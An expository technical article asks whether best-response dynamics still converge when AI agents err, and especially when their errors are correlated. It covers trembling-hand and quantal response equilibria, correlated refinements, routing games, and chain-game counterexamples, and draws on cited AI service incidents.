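# Best-response dynamics with mistakes: does convergence survive when AI agents err, and err together?

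## Best responses, mistakes and the question of correlation

In best-response dynamics, the players in a game repeatedly switch to whichever action serves them best given what the others are currently doing. Economists use it as a simple model of how people or firms might arrive at a stable pattern of behaviour. Computer scientists use it to analyse protocols, the rules by which machines share a network or a market without central control. *Best-Response Mechanisms* (Nisan, Schapira and colleagues, 2011) treats models of internet routing, congestion control and cost sharing as instances of this process. The process has been proved to settle down in some games, but in their basic form the proofs assume that players never err. AI agents do err, and agents built on the same model may err in the same way at the same time. Whether the process still settles under those conditions is an open and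 fairly practical question.

### A game and an order of moves

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. For example, suppose two delivery robots repeatedly meet head-on in a corridor, and each can move to its left or its right. If they make the same choice, they pass and each gets 1; otherwise they block each other and each gets 0.

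| | Robot 2: left | Robot 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot 1: right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An action is a best response if no other action would give the player a higher payoff, given what the others are doing. When robot 2 keeps left, robot 1's best response is to keep left too. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. If we exclude random choices, this game has two equilibria, both left and both right. Each is strict, meaning that a robot that deviates alone does worse (0 instead of 1). Game theorists call this a coordination game because the players gain by matching their actions. Here the payoffs favour neither side. Road traffic has the same structure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how interacting AI systems fail, illustrates it with two driving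 models, one trained to pull right for an ambulance and the other to pull left.

Turning the game into a process requires a schedule, which is a rule for who updates at each step. Suppose robot 1 is on the left and robot 2 is on the right. If they update one at a time, whoever moves first joins the other, and neither has a reason to move again. If they update simultaneously, each switches to the side the other is leaving, and they keep swapping forever. *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Penna, 2012) uses this same game to illustrate that the payoffs alone do not determine whether play converges.

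*Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (2021) distinguishes schedules in which players move in random order from "clockwork" ones, in which they take turns in fixed rotation. Ferraioli and Penna cover both, along with simultaneous moves, under a single fairness condition that each player must get at least one turn in any R consecutive steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Fixed rotation among n players meets this condition with R = n and ε = 0, and simultaneous moves meet it with R = 1 and ε = 0.

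In real networks, messages may also arrive late or never. Nisan, Schapira and Zohar (2008), in *Asynchronous Best-Reply Dynamics*, consider players who learn of each other's moves through such messages, so a player can respond to an action the other has already abandoned. Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues (2013), in *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, point out that this is ordinary, because a computer can do many calculations in the few milliseconds that light needs to cross a continent.

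### What it means for convergence to survive mistakes

A mistake, or tremble, is an update to an action that is not a best response. Ferraioli and Penna call a player's rule p-imperfect if the player fails to choose the best response with probability at most p at each update. The cause can be a slip in the calculation or poor knowledge of what the others are doing. Because p is a ceiling, the rule leaves room for players who err more in some situations than in others, for example players who make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. (Game theorists have also built mistakes into the idea of equilibrium itself, in trembling-hand perfection and quantal response.)

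Without mistakes, play that reaches a strict equilibrium stays there. With mistakes, "convergence survives" can mean at least three different things:

- **Reaching it.** Play arrives at an equilibrium within some stated number of steps, with high probability. This may be enough for two agents who negotiate a price, sign and stop.
- **Staying there.** Play spends most of its time at an equilibrium. A routing protocol that runs for years needs this, since a single visit to a stable configuration is of little use to anyone sending data.
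- **Ending at the same one.** Play settles on the equilibrium it would have settled on had nobody erred. If the game has only one equilibrium this adds nothing, but many games have several, and the players may not be indifferent between them.

The corridor example shows how widely these standards can differ. Suppose a coin toss decides which robot updates next, and the mover errs with probability exactly 0.01. After any update, the mover matches the other robot with probability 0.99, so the pair reaches an equilibrium at the first update 99% of the time and is at an equilibrium in 99% of later steps. Convergence therefore survives by the first two standards.

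The process has not converged in the third sense. Suppose both robots are on the left and one slips to the right. If the same robot updates next, it will normally move back. If the other robot updates next, it will normally move to the right too, since that is now its best response. Half of all slips therefore end with the pair on the other side, which happens about once in 200 updates. Over a long run the robots spend equal time on the left and right, wherever they began, whereas without slips they would have stayed on one side.

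### Independent mistakes and linked ones

Mistakes are independent when one player's error carries no information about anyone else's, or about the next error by the same player. Much of the theory makes this assumption, mostly because it keeps the arithmetic simple: if each of two robots errs with probability p, both err in the same round with probability p². More generally, if ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 for independence, 1 if they always err together), the probability that both err is

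p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is 0.01, independent robots err together once in 10,000 rounds. Joint errors rise to about 50 in 10,000 at ρ = 0.5 and to 100 at ρ = 1. Each robot's own error rate is 1% in all three cases, so testing the robots separately would not reveal the correlation.

In the small case of two robots, correlated errors make the pair more likely to stay at some equilibrium but less likely to stay at the same one. When both robots are on the left and update simultaneously, independent errors put exactly one of them on the wrong side in nearly 2% of rounds, and the two then start swapping sides. Perfectly correlated errors never cause this, because both robots move to the right together and still match. However, these errors make the pair change sides once every hundred rounds on average.

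AI agents' mistakes can be correlated for several reasons, and the resulting correlations behave differently enough over time that a single number such as ρ can leave out what matters.

**A common shock** is an event that makes many players err at the same moment. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) of its coding agent, Claude Code, telling the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line, combined with other prompt changes, hurt coding quality in three models at once, and the company withdrew it on April 20. In one later test, quality dropped by 3% for two of the models. A shock like this makes agents' errors correlated by raising p for all of them over the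 same four days, even though it doesn't force every agent to fail on every task.

A shock also doesn't have to reach everyone. In August 2025 a fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the share of misrouted requests as 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, while on Google's cloud platform it stayed below 0.0004%. One agent could therefore have been misrouted while another running on the same model was not. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to get the same server next time. This stickiness breaks independence over time even for a single agent.

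A **shared bias** is a tendency of several agents to give the same wrong answer in the same situation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the hypothetical example of a bank's fraud-detection system with five specialised agents, all adapted from one language model. Fraudsters find a turn of phrase that the underlying model always misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. No event set this off, and no agent misled another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a reason to expect such cases. Advanced models are so expensive to build that a small number of similar ones will probably power many agents. Choosing different models may not remove the problem, since Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that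 different models often give the same wrong answer too.

Shared bias makes an average error rate a poor guide. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time might be wrong at random, or every time in one situation out of a hundred. If that situation is the equilibrium, the agent will leave it at every opportunity. Ferraioli and Penna's ceiling handles this correctly, since p for such an agent is 1, but estimating p from a benchmark score would give 0.01.

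**Contagion** occurs when one agent's error enters another agent's input. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Each of these later agents responds sensibly to the information it receives. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) bases its definition of error propagation on this kind of reliance, and counts an agent as having adopted a false claim once its own output uses that claim as a premise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar path as common in a study of failed runs, where a false belief in one agent's record of the task passes into a message and then affects another agent's action.

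Contagion differs from ordinary best-response dynamics, though the two are easy to confuse. If one robot moves right by mistake and the other follows, the follower has made no mistake, because right is by then its best response. In contagion, the first robot would stay on the left but report that it had moved right, and the second would err by acting on the report. Contagion also takes time, because each step needs at least one message, whereas a shock or a shared bias can affect all the agents in a single round.

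In practice the mechanisms occur together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale failures, notes that shared models, data or instructions can produce correlated errors, which technical and institutional dependencies then pass on. The mechanisms still call for different tests. Running the same input again should give a better answer if a shock has passed, but not if the agents share a bias. Contagion stops if someone cuts the channel between the agents.

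### Why it matters for agents without a controller

Many systems have no central controller to announce the equilibrium and reset agents that stray from it. Engelberg and colleagues note that the routers that direct traffic between the internet's separate networks in effect play best responses to one another, and that oscillations in their choices can cause serious outages. Senders that share a congested line adjust to each other in a similar way. Bargaining poses a related problem because each agent weighs a better deal against the risk of refusal, and two agents that misjudge this trade-off in the same direction can end up with incompatible demands.

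When firms' errors are positively correlated, they shift total output more than independent errors do. Suppose ten firms each decide how much to produce, their total output sets the market price, and each firm's software overshoots or undershoots by 10 units with equal probability. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and total output is typically off by about 32 units. If all ten firms run the same model and err in the same direction, total output is off by 100 units.

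Conventional protocols are programmed to best-respond, but language-model agents are not, so whether they do must be established separately. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) addresses this theoretically. It examines what follows if an agent updates its beliefs from what it observes and eventually acts nearly optimally on them. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) addresses it experimentally, setting language-model agents against best-responding agents in a simulated market.

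### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every game and every run that meets its assumptions, and a single counterexample can rule out a guarantee. But the assumptions may not hold, and the one most at risk here is that agents err independently. In simulations, a researcher can vary the correlation between agents' mistakes while holding everything else fixed. This isolates the effect of correlation within the model but doesn't show how correlated real agents' mistakes are.

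Laboratory experiments with people or language models can show what form mistakes take and whether play converges, though usually in small games with few players. Tests that put the same questions to many AI models measure how often their errors coincide, but not what happens when the models respond to one another. Reid and colleagues recommend combining several methods for this reason, and moving from simulation to real use in stages.

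Field observations are realistic, but their causes are hard to establish. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, three assistants from rival companies, went down at the same time. Walker (2026) described this as unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had identified no common cause. The overlap looked like a common shock but may have been a coincidence.

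## Equilibrium concepts that allow for mistakes

The definition of Nash equilibrium assumes that nobody errs. Some equilibria depend heavily on that assumption, and game theorists have two standard ways of dropping it. Trembling-hand perfection keeps only the equilibria in which each player's strategy is still a best response when opponents make some vanishingly rare mistakes. In quantal response equilibrium, mistakes need not be rare, but those that lose more payoff are less likely. Both concepts usually treat the players' mistakes as independent, which matters once a player faces two or more opponents.

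### Trembling-hand perfection

Selten (1975) introduced the idea in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, which studies games played in stages. An equilibrium of such a game can include an absurd plan for a stage that play never reaches, because a plan that is never carried out doesn't reduce the player's payoff. If players sometimes make mistakes, however, play occasionally reaches every stage, and a bad plan lowers the player's expected payoff.

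The definition uses perturbed games, which are copies of the original game with a floor under every action's probability. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, state it in roughly this form:

1. For each player i and action a, fix a minimum probability ηᵢ(a) > 0, with each player's minimums adding up to less than 1.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players may randomise as they like but must respect these minimums.
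3. Let all the minimums shrink to zero. If the equilibria found along the way approach some combination of strategies σ, then σ is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, as long as players remember what they knew and did earlier. Every perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but even a very small game can have a Nash equilibrium that isn't perfect.

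| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. At (B, B), a player who moves alone to A still gets 0, so nobody gains by moving. But if the other player slips from B to A with probability ε, choosing A earns ε on average and choosing B earns 0, so A is better however small ε is. No sequence of trembles can support (B, B), so (A, A) is the only perfect equilibrium.

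B is a problem because it is weakly dominated, meaning it is never better than A and sometimes worse. As Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, an equilibrium of a two-player game is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated, which a computer can check quickly. With three players, checking whether an equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard (no fast general method is known), and they prove that this holds even when all three always receive the same payoff.

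### The logit rule and quantal response equilibrium

Perfection is about mistakes in the limit. To say how players behave when they err at some actual rate, one needs a rule for how often they make each mistake. The most common is the logit response. If action a has expected payoff u(a), the player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b. The parameter λ measures precision. At λ = 0 payoffs have no influence and every action is equally likely. As λ grows without limit, the player comes to choose only best responses.

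With two actions whose payoffs differ by x, the chance of choosing the worse one is 1/(1 + exp(λx)). At λ = 2, a player makes a mistake that lowers its payoff by 1 about 12% of the time, and one that lowers it by 5 about once in 22,000 choices. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe this as replacing best responses with "better responses". Since λ multiplies payoffs, its value depends on their units. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so researchers can't simply apply an estimate from one game to another with different stakes.

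In a game, a player's expected payoffs depend on how noisily the others play. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium as a state in which everyone's choice probabilities are noisy responses to everyone else's. In the A/B game, let both players choose A with probability q. Choosing A then earns q and choosing B earns 0, so the equilibrium condition under the logit rule is

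q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λq)).

The solution is q = 0.5 at λ = 0, about 0.66 at λ = 1 and about 0.993 at λ = 5. It never falls below one half, so these equilibria cannot converge to (B, B). The logit rule and Selten's trembles give the same result here.

Noise can shift play systematically away from a Nash equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria*, part of the documentation for the game-theory software Gambit, uses a matching game that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed. Player 1 wins 1.1141 if both choose the first action and 0.2785 if both choose the second, while player 2 wins 1.1141 whenever they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses the first action 50% of the time and player 2 chooses it 20% of the time. Solving the two logit equations at λ = 2 raises these probabilities to about 62% and 37%. Player 1 favours the action with the larger prize, and player 2, who wants to avoid a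 match, responds too weakly to cancel that effect.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ grows, and that in most games the theory selects one Nash equilibrium. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, describe the usual way to find it: start from uniform random play at λ = 0 and follow the curve of equilibria as λ rises. The selection result does not cover the corridor game with the two delivery robots. If each robot goes left half the time, the other is indifferent between the two sides, so the logit rule keeps it at one half for every λ. Following the curve therefore leads to the robots blocking each other half the time, rather than to either convention that would let them pass.

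### How likely one mistake is compared with another

Selten's definition requires only one sequence of trembles that works, and the analyst may choose how likely each mistake is relative to the others. Anagnostides and colleagues discuss an example by the economist Roger Myerson that shows how permissive this is. The example adds a third, plainly bad action C for each player to the A/B game. Both players lose 9 if one chooses A and the other C, and both lose 7 in any other case involving C.

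If the other player intends B but slips to A with probability ε and to C with probability δ, choosing A earns ε − 9δ and choosing B earns −7δ. B is therefore the better reply whenever δ is more than half of ε. This holds when the two slips are equally likely, so (B, B) is perfect. The possibility of slipping to C makes it perfect, even though nobody wants to play C and nobody should want to be in (B, B).

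This rescue fails under the logit rule. Switching from B to C by mistake lowers a player's payoff by about 7, while switching from B to A lowers it by almost nothing, so at any high λ mistakes to C are far rarer than mistakes to A. Myerson used the same idea to define proper equilibrium, a stricter version of perfection in which a worse mistake may be at most ε times as likely as a less harmful one. The only proper equilibrium in this game is (A, A).

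*Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000) shows that a theory in which more harmful mistakes are rarer is not stricter than Selten's in every game. In its model, players can reduce their mistakes through effort, and they take more care when more is at stake. In a game where player 1 loses something by choosing B rather than T only if player 2 errs, and player 2 has much to lose by erring, player 2 errs very rarely. Player 1 then has little reason to avoid B and keeps choosing it a fixed share of the time, even as avoiding mistakes becomes almost effortless. Selten's perfection rules this outcome out because B is weakly dominated.

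The claim that mistakes are rarer when they lose more payoff also depends on an assumption about where mistakes come from. One can derive the logit rule by supposing that a player misjudges the payoff of each action by a random amount, with errors that are independent across actions and follow the same distribution. Goeree and colleagues give an example in which the errors follow different distributions. Action 1 has a payoff of 1 and action 2 has a payoff of 2. The player always judges action 2 correctly but overrates action 1 by 2 with some probability, and otherwise underrates it by enough to make the average error zero. If the player overrates action 1 nine times in ten, they take the worse action nine times in ten. An AI agent with a bias towards one kind of answer could behave much like this, and one could not detect the bias from a λ estimated in other situations.

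### Where independence between players enters

Both concepts multiply the players' separate probabilities to get the probability of a combination of actions. Bland and Turocy's definition does this explicitly. This is harmless with two players, because each has one opponent and only that opponent's error rate matters. A player with two opponents may also care how often those opponents err together.

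Suppose one of three players can choose a safe action with a payoff of 0 or a risky one with a payoff of −100 if both other players err and 0.1 otherwise. Each of the other players errs with probability 0.01. If their mistakes are independent, the risky action's expected payoff is 0.1 × 0.9999 − 100 × 0.0001, or about +0.09. If their mistakes always coincide, it is 0.1 × 0.99 − 100 × 0.01, or about −0.90.

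| | Independent mistakes | Mistakes that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both others err, at p = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Value of the risky action, at p = 0.01 | +0.09 | −0.90 |
| Highest p at which the risky action is still better | about 3.2% | about 0.1% |

A correlation well below 1 is enough to reverse the decision. The risky action stops being worthwhile once the chance of a joint error passes about 0.001. By the formula for joint errors, p² + ρp(1 − p), that happens at a correlation ρ of about 0.09 when p is 0.01. Above that correlation, a player who knew each opponent's error rate exactly but assumed independence would wrongly take the risky action.

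### Why strict equilibria survive

The last row of the table also shows that even when the others always err together, the risky action is still better if they err rarely enough. Likewise, in every strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action remains the best response if the others err rarely enough, even when they always err together.

At a strict equilibrium, let g be the least that any player loses by deviating alone when nobody else errs, and let D be the most that a deviation could gain when somebody does. If q is the chance that at least one of the others errs, then staying put beats deviating by at least

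(1 − q)g − qD,

which is positive whenever q < g/(g + D). With n players who each err with probability at most p, q can't exceed (n − 1)p. This is true for any correlation, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. A strict equilibrium therefore stays an equilibrium whenever p is below g/((n − 1)(g + D)), and since that number is positive, it survives every sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero.

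Correlation can then matter in two ways. First, it can determine whether a non-strict equilibrium survives. At such an equilibrium, a player is indifferent between some actions until somebody errs, so the pattern of rare errors breaks the tie. Second, correlation can matter when the error rate is not negligible. In the risk example, g is 0.1 and D is 100, so the guarantee covers only error rates below 0.05%. The guarantee also requires p to be small at the equilibrium itself, which fails for agents that share a bias in that situation.

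How small the tremble probability must be depends heavily on the game. Anagnostides and colleagues construct games with 4n + 1 players and two actions each in which, for any tremble probability between 1/2^(2ⁿ) and 1/2, the perturbed game has an equilibrium where some player's probabilities differ by at least one half from those in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. For n = 5, this means 21 players and trembles as rare as one in four billion. These games are designed to produce this result, and their trembles are independent, but they are a good reason not to assume that a theorem about vanishing mistakes applies at a 1% error rate.

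### Refinements for correlated mistakes

Several economists have extended perfection to mistakes that may be linked. They start from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light is a rough example, although its signals are public.

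The proposals differ over who makes the mistakes and how likely joint ones can be:

- **Acceptable correlated equilibrium**, which Myerson proposed in 1986, has players slip when they act, and lets their slips be correlated. But a slip by a larger group must be far rarer than one by a smaller group, with the ratio going to zero in the limit.
- **Perfect correlated equilibrium** comes from Dhillon and Mertens (1996), in *Perfect correlated equilibria*. They apply Selten's definition to the whole game, mediator included, so players slip independently once they have their recommendations. Marchesi and Gatti later carried this approach over to games played in stages and kept the independence.
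- **Correlated perfect equilibrium** comes from Huang, Kline and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*. Here the mediator is faulty. One garbled message can misdirect several players at once, so a joint error may be as likely as a single one, or likelier.

Huang and colleagues use a three-player game of Myerson's to show that the choice matters. Players 1 and 2 each choose x, y or z, and player 3 chooses x or y. If player 3 chooses y, the payoffs are 3, 3 and 1 whatever the others do. If player 3 chooses x, the payoffs are as follows.

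| | Player 2: x | Player 2: y | Player 2: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: x | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Player 1: y | 0, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Player 1: z | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

When all three players choose y, player 3 would lose by moving to x. Player 3's choice of y fixes the payoffs of players 1 and 2, so they are indifferent among all their actions. What they should do depends entirely on what happens in the rare case that player 3 plays x.

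Suppose joint errors are much rarer than single ones. If player 3 errs, player 2 can be almost sure that player 1 is still at y, so player 2 should move to z, which gives 3 rather than 0. But player 1 wants to match player 2 and would follow to z, sending player 2 back to y. If they randomise evenly between y and z, each averages 1.5, less than the 2 that x would give. Once both choose x, player 3 prefers x too, and players 1 and 2 get 1 each instead of 3. Everyone at x is a strict equilibrium, and Myerson showed that it is the only acceptable one. The same holds under Dhillon and Mertens's definition, since their equilibria are always acceptable.

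A faulty mediator can keep everyone at y. Huang and colleagues give the intended outcome a weight of 1 and most erroneous outcomes a small weight ε. They give 3ε to the outcome in which only player 3 is mistakenly told x, and 7ε to the one in which player 3 is told x and player 1 is told z, although it involves two errors. When player 3 errs, player 1 is now usually at z, and against z, y gives player 2 a payoff of 3. With these weights, player 2's payoff from the error cases is 21ε for either x or y and 9ε for z, so y is optimal. A similar calculation shows that y is also optimal for player 1, so everyone at y is a correlated perfect equilibrium.

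In this game, then, allowing joint errors to be common lets an extra outcome survive, and that outcome is better for two of the three players. But neither kind of error is always the harsher test. Huang and colleagues also construct an equilibrium that survives independent slips but not a faulty mediator. It depends on players 1 and 2 explaining the same surprise differently, because each knows they didn't slip and suspects the other. When every error comes from one mediator, they have no such private knowledge and can't disagree in this way.

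Every equilibrium that is perfect in Selten's sense is also correlated perfect, and no correlated perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated action. (B, B) in the A/B game is therefore not correlated perfect, even though that definition allows for a faulty mediator. For AI agents, the mediator model fits best when several agents take instructions from one service that can garble those instructions. Agents that share a model but act alone have no mediator, but their situation gives no reason to assume, as Myerson requires, that joint errors are far rarer than single ones. There is also a correlated version of quantal response equilibrium for mistakes whose probability does not shrink to zero.

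### From a resting point to a process

None of these concepts implies that play reaches the equilibrium. Two robots that each toss a fair coin in the corridor are at a perfect equilibrium, because every action already has positive probability and neither robot can do better. Robots that take turns best-responding never reach this equilibrium, because they match after one update. In the matching game from Gambit's documentation, a perfect equilibrium exists, and so does a quantal response equilibrium for every λ, but players who take turns best-responding cycle through the four outcomes forever.

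Experience doesn't necessarily reduce players' mistakes. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) quotes McKelvey and Palfrey's expectation that experience lets players estimate payoffs more precisely, which would raise λ over time. That reasoning applies when a player's environment is stationary, which it isn't when opponents are also learning. Finding a quantal response equilibrium is a separate mathematical problem from determining what players do in the long run if they keep updating by the logit rule.

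Anagnostides and colleagues prove a result about reaching equilibrium in a class of congestion games. In a congestion game, each player picks some resources, such as servers or roads, and the delay on each depends on how many players use it. These games are potential games, which means that whenever one player switches, a single function changes by exactly that player's gain. When players move one at a time, every improvement moves this function in the same direction, so play can't cycle.

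The proof considers best-response steps in the perturbed game, where every action has at least a tiny probability ε. A player compares actions first by their payoffs when nobody errs. If these tie, the player compares the effects of single errors, then of double errors, and so on. In the A/B game, for example, a player at (B, B) finds a tie at the first comparison and moves to A at the second. The process reaches a perfect equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, provided that

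- all players have the same set of options;
- the options have a structure called a matroid, the simplest case being that each player picks exactly one resource from a list;
- ε is vanishingly small.

Without the first condition, trembles could make the delay on a resource depend on which players use it as well as how many, and the perturbed game might no longer be a congestion game.

This is encouraging, but the players in the process only take the possibility of mistakes into account and never make any. The order of comparison also depends on mistakes being independent, since a double error comes after a single one only if its probability is of order ε² rather than ε. If agents' mistakes always coincided, single and double errors would belong in the same comparison, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

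Outside this class, accounting for mistakes can make convergence much faster or much slower. Anagnostides and colleagues describe games in which ordinary best responses always settle quickly, but the perturbed version can take exponentially many steps. In these games, groups of three players vote on each part of a hard optimisation problem. Once a group is unanimous, no single member can change the group's vote, so ordinary players stop there. Players who allow for errors know that one of the other two might slip, which would make their own vote decisive, so they keep working through the problem.

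In a second class of games, two extra players can remove the hard problem by both choosing an action e, which gives everyone a large reward. If neither starts at e, neither gains by switching to it alone, and ordinary best responses can take exponentially many steps to settle. If each allows for the chance that the other chooses e by mistake, both switch to it at once, for the same reason that players leave (B, B), and play settles in polynomially many steps.

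## Proofs that bound how many mistakes convergence can bear

The strongest convergence guarantees cover games solvable by elimination, where repeatedly removing actions that are never a best response leaves a single outcome. If nobody errs, best-response play in such a game converges under any schedule. Ferraioli and Penna showed that when players do err, even a tiny error rate can prevent convergence if the order of moves is bad enough, but that play still converges below a certain error rate. Their proof of the second result doesn't require mistakes to be independent.

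### Convergence without mistakes

An action is never a best response if, whatever the others do, the player has a better one. Nisan and colleagues use a small game to show what eliminating such actions can and can't guarantee.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 does better with B than with A in both columns, so we can cross out A. Against B, player 2 does better with D, so we can cross out C too. That leaves (B, D), the only Nash equilibrium.

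Best-response play follows the same sequence of eliminations. Define a round as a stretch of play in which every player moves at least once. After one round, nobody is using the action eliminated first, since no best-responding player picks it. The players then face a smaller game, and the next round removes the next action. Nisan and colleagues used this argument to prove that play reaches the equilibrium within ℓ rounds, where ℓ is the length of the shortest elimination sequence. With n players who have at most m actions each, ℓ is at most n(m − 1). The result holds for any starting actions, whether players move one at a time, all together or in any mixture.

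Some well-known problems have this structure. In one, students must pair up as roommates, and each ranks the others. If the rankings contain no cycles, two students must rank each other first, so each can rule out every other proposal. The same argument then applies to the remaining students. In another, senders share network links that divide their capacity equally. The link with the smallest share per sender guarantees that share to everyone who uses it, so those senders can rule out transmitting any less. In both cases ℓ is at most n.

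The corridor game with the two robots is not solvable by elimination, because whichever side one robot picks, picking the same side is a best response for the other. The theorem therefore does not cover this game, but a weaker condition would not always guarantee convergence. Engelberg and colleagues proved that when news of moves can be delayed arbitrarily, and each player has two actions and never faces a tie, convergence is guaranteed only in games solvable by elimination.

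### When following the protocol pays

Convergence doesn't imply that players want to follow the protocol. In the game above, player 1 gets 1 at the equilibrium. If player 1 always plays A, player 2's best response is C, and player 1 gets 2.

Nisan and colleagues rule this out by also requiring a "clear outcome". For each player i, there must be an order of elimination in which, just before the first of i's own actions is eliminated, the equilibrium is i's best outcome in the remaining game. The game above fails this condition because player 1's actions are eliminated first, when (B, D) is far from player 1's best outcome.

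For the proof, suppose everyone except player i best-responds. The eliminations that come before i's turn don't depend on what i does, so they go ahead anyway. Play ends up in the remaining game, where i can't do better than the equilibrium. So best-responding is incentive compatible, meaning that no player gains by departing from it if the others stick to it. This standard counts only a player's final payoff, or the long-run payoff if play never stops, not anything earned on the way.

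### Routing between networks as a game

The internet consists of many separate networks, and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) sets the routes between them. Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008), in *Interdomain Routing and Games*, modelled this as a game whose players are networks sending traffic to one destination. Each network chooses which neighbour to forward its traffic to, and its payoff depends on how highly it ranks the resulting route. Under BGP, each network picks the route it ranks highest among those its neighbours last announced, then announces its choice. This is best-response play with partial and sometimes outdated information.

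A routing game may have no equilibrium. *Routing Regardless of Network Stability* (2012) recalls a condition that guarantees exactly one, the absence of a "dispute wheel". Roughly, a dispute wheel is a ring of networks that each prefer routing through the next one to using a route of their own. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) shows that BGP is not guaranteed to settle when there is more than one equilibrium.

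Elimination works when there is no dispute wheel, because some network can then secure its favourite route whatever the undecided networks do. We fix that network's choice and repeat, and this takes at most n eliminations for n networks. Levin and colleagues also proved that following BGP is incentive compatible in realistic settings.

### How one slip can travel through a chain

Ferraioli and Penna's negative result uses a game in which n players stand in a chain and each chooses 0 or 1. A player prefers 1 if everyone earlier in the chain chooses 1, and prefers 0 otherwise. Player 1 has nobody earlier, so it always prefers 1. Once player 1 has ruled out 0, player 2 can do the same, and so on down the chain. The game is therefore solvable in n eliminations, and in the only equilibrium everyone chooses 1.

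The schedule is the harmful part. Players move one at a time in a fixed sequence built up recursively:

- for two players, 1 2;
- for three, 1 2 1 3;
- for four, 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4.

Each sequence repeats forever. For n players, each repetition has 2ⁿ⁻¹ moves, and the last player gets only one. Between any two moves by the same player (other than the last), a player later in the chain moves. A slip therefore always reaches a later player before the player who made it can correct it.

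Suppose that four players are all at 1, and player 1 slips on the fifth move of the cycle.

| Move | Player | What the player does | Actions of players 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Slips to 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 2 | Responds to player 1 with 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 7 | 1 | Returns to 1 | 1 0 1 1 |
| 8 | 4 | Responds to player 2 with 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 of next cycle | 2 | Returns to 1 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 8 of next cycle | 4 | Returns to 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

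Only the first of these moves is a mistake. Player 1 corrects it two moves later, but by then player 2 has reacted, and player 4 reacts to player 2. Player 4 then has to wait a full cycle for another turn. The one mistake keeps play away from the equilibrium for 11 moves.

With more players the wait grows exponentially. If players err only by choosing 0 when they should choose 1, the last player ends a cycle at 1 only if nobody slipped during the cycle. The chance of that is

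(1 − p)^(2ⁿ⁻¹).

With 21 players, a cycle has 1,048,576 moves. If each move has a 3 in a million chance of being a mistake, about 4.3% of cycles contain no mistakes, so play is at the equilibrium at most about 4.3% of the time. Ferraioli and Penna prove more generally that for any δ above zero, there is a chain game and an error rate exponentially small in n for which the probability of being at the equilibrium is at most δ at every step, provided the last player starts at 0.

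They add that play is then also unlikely to have reached the equilibrium at any earlier time, but this doesn't follow from their proof, which bounds the probability at each moment separately. In the example with 21 players, each cycle has an independent 4.3% chance of ending at the equilibrium, so the players have about a 99% chance of reaching it at least once within 100 cycles, although they don't stay there.

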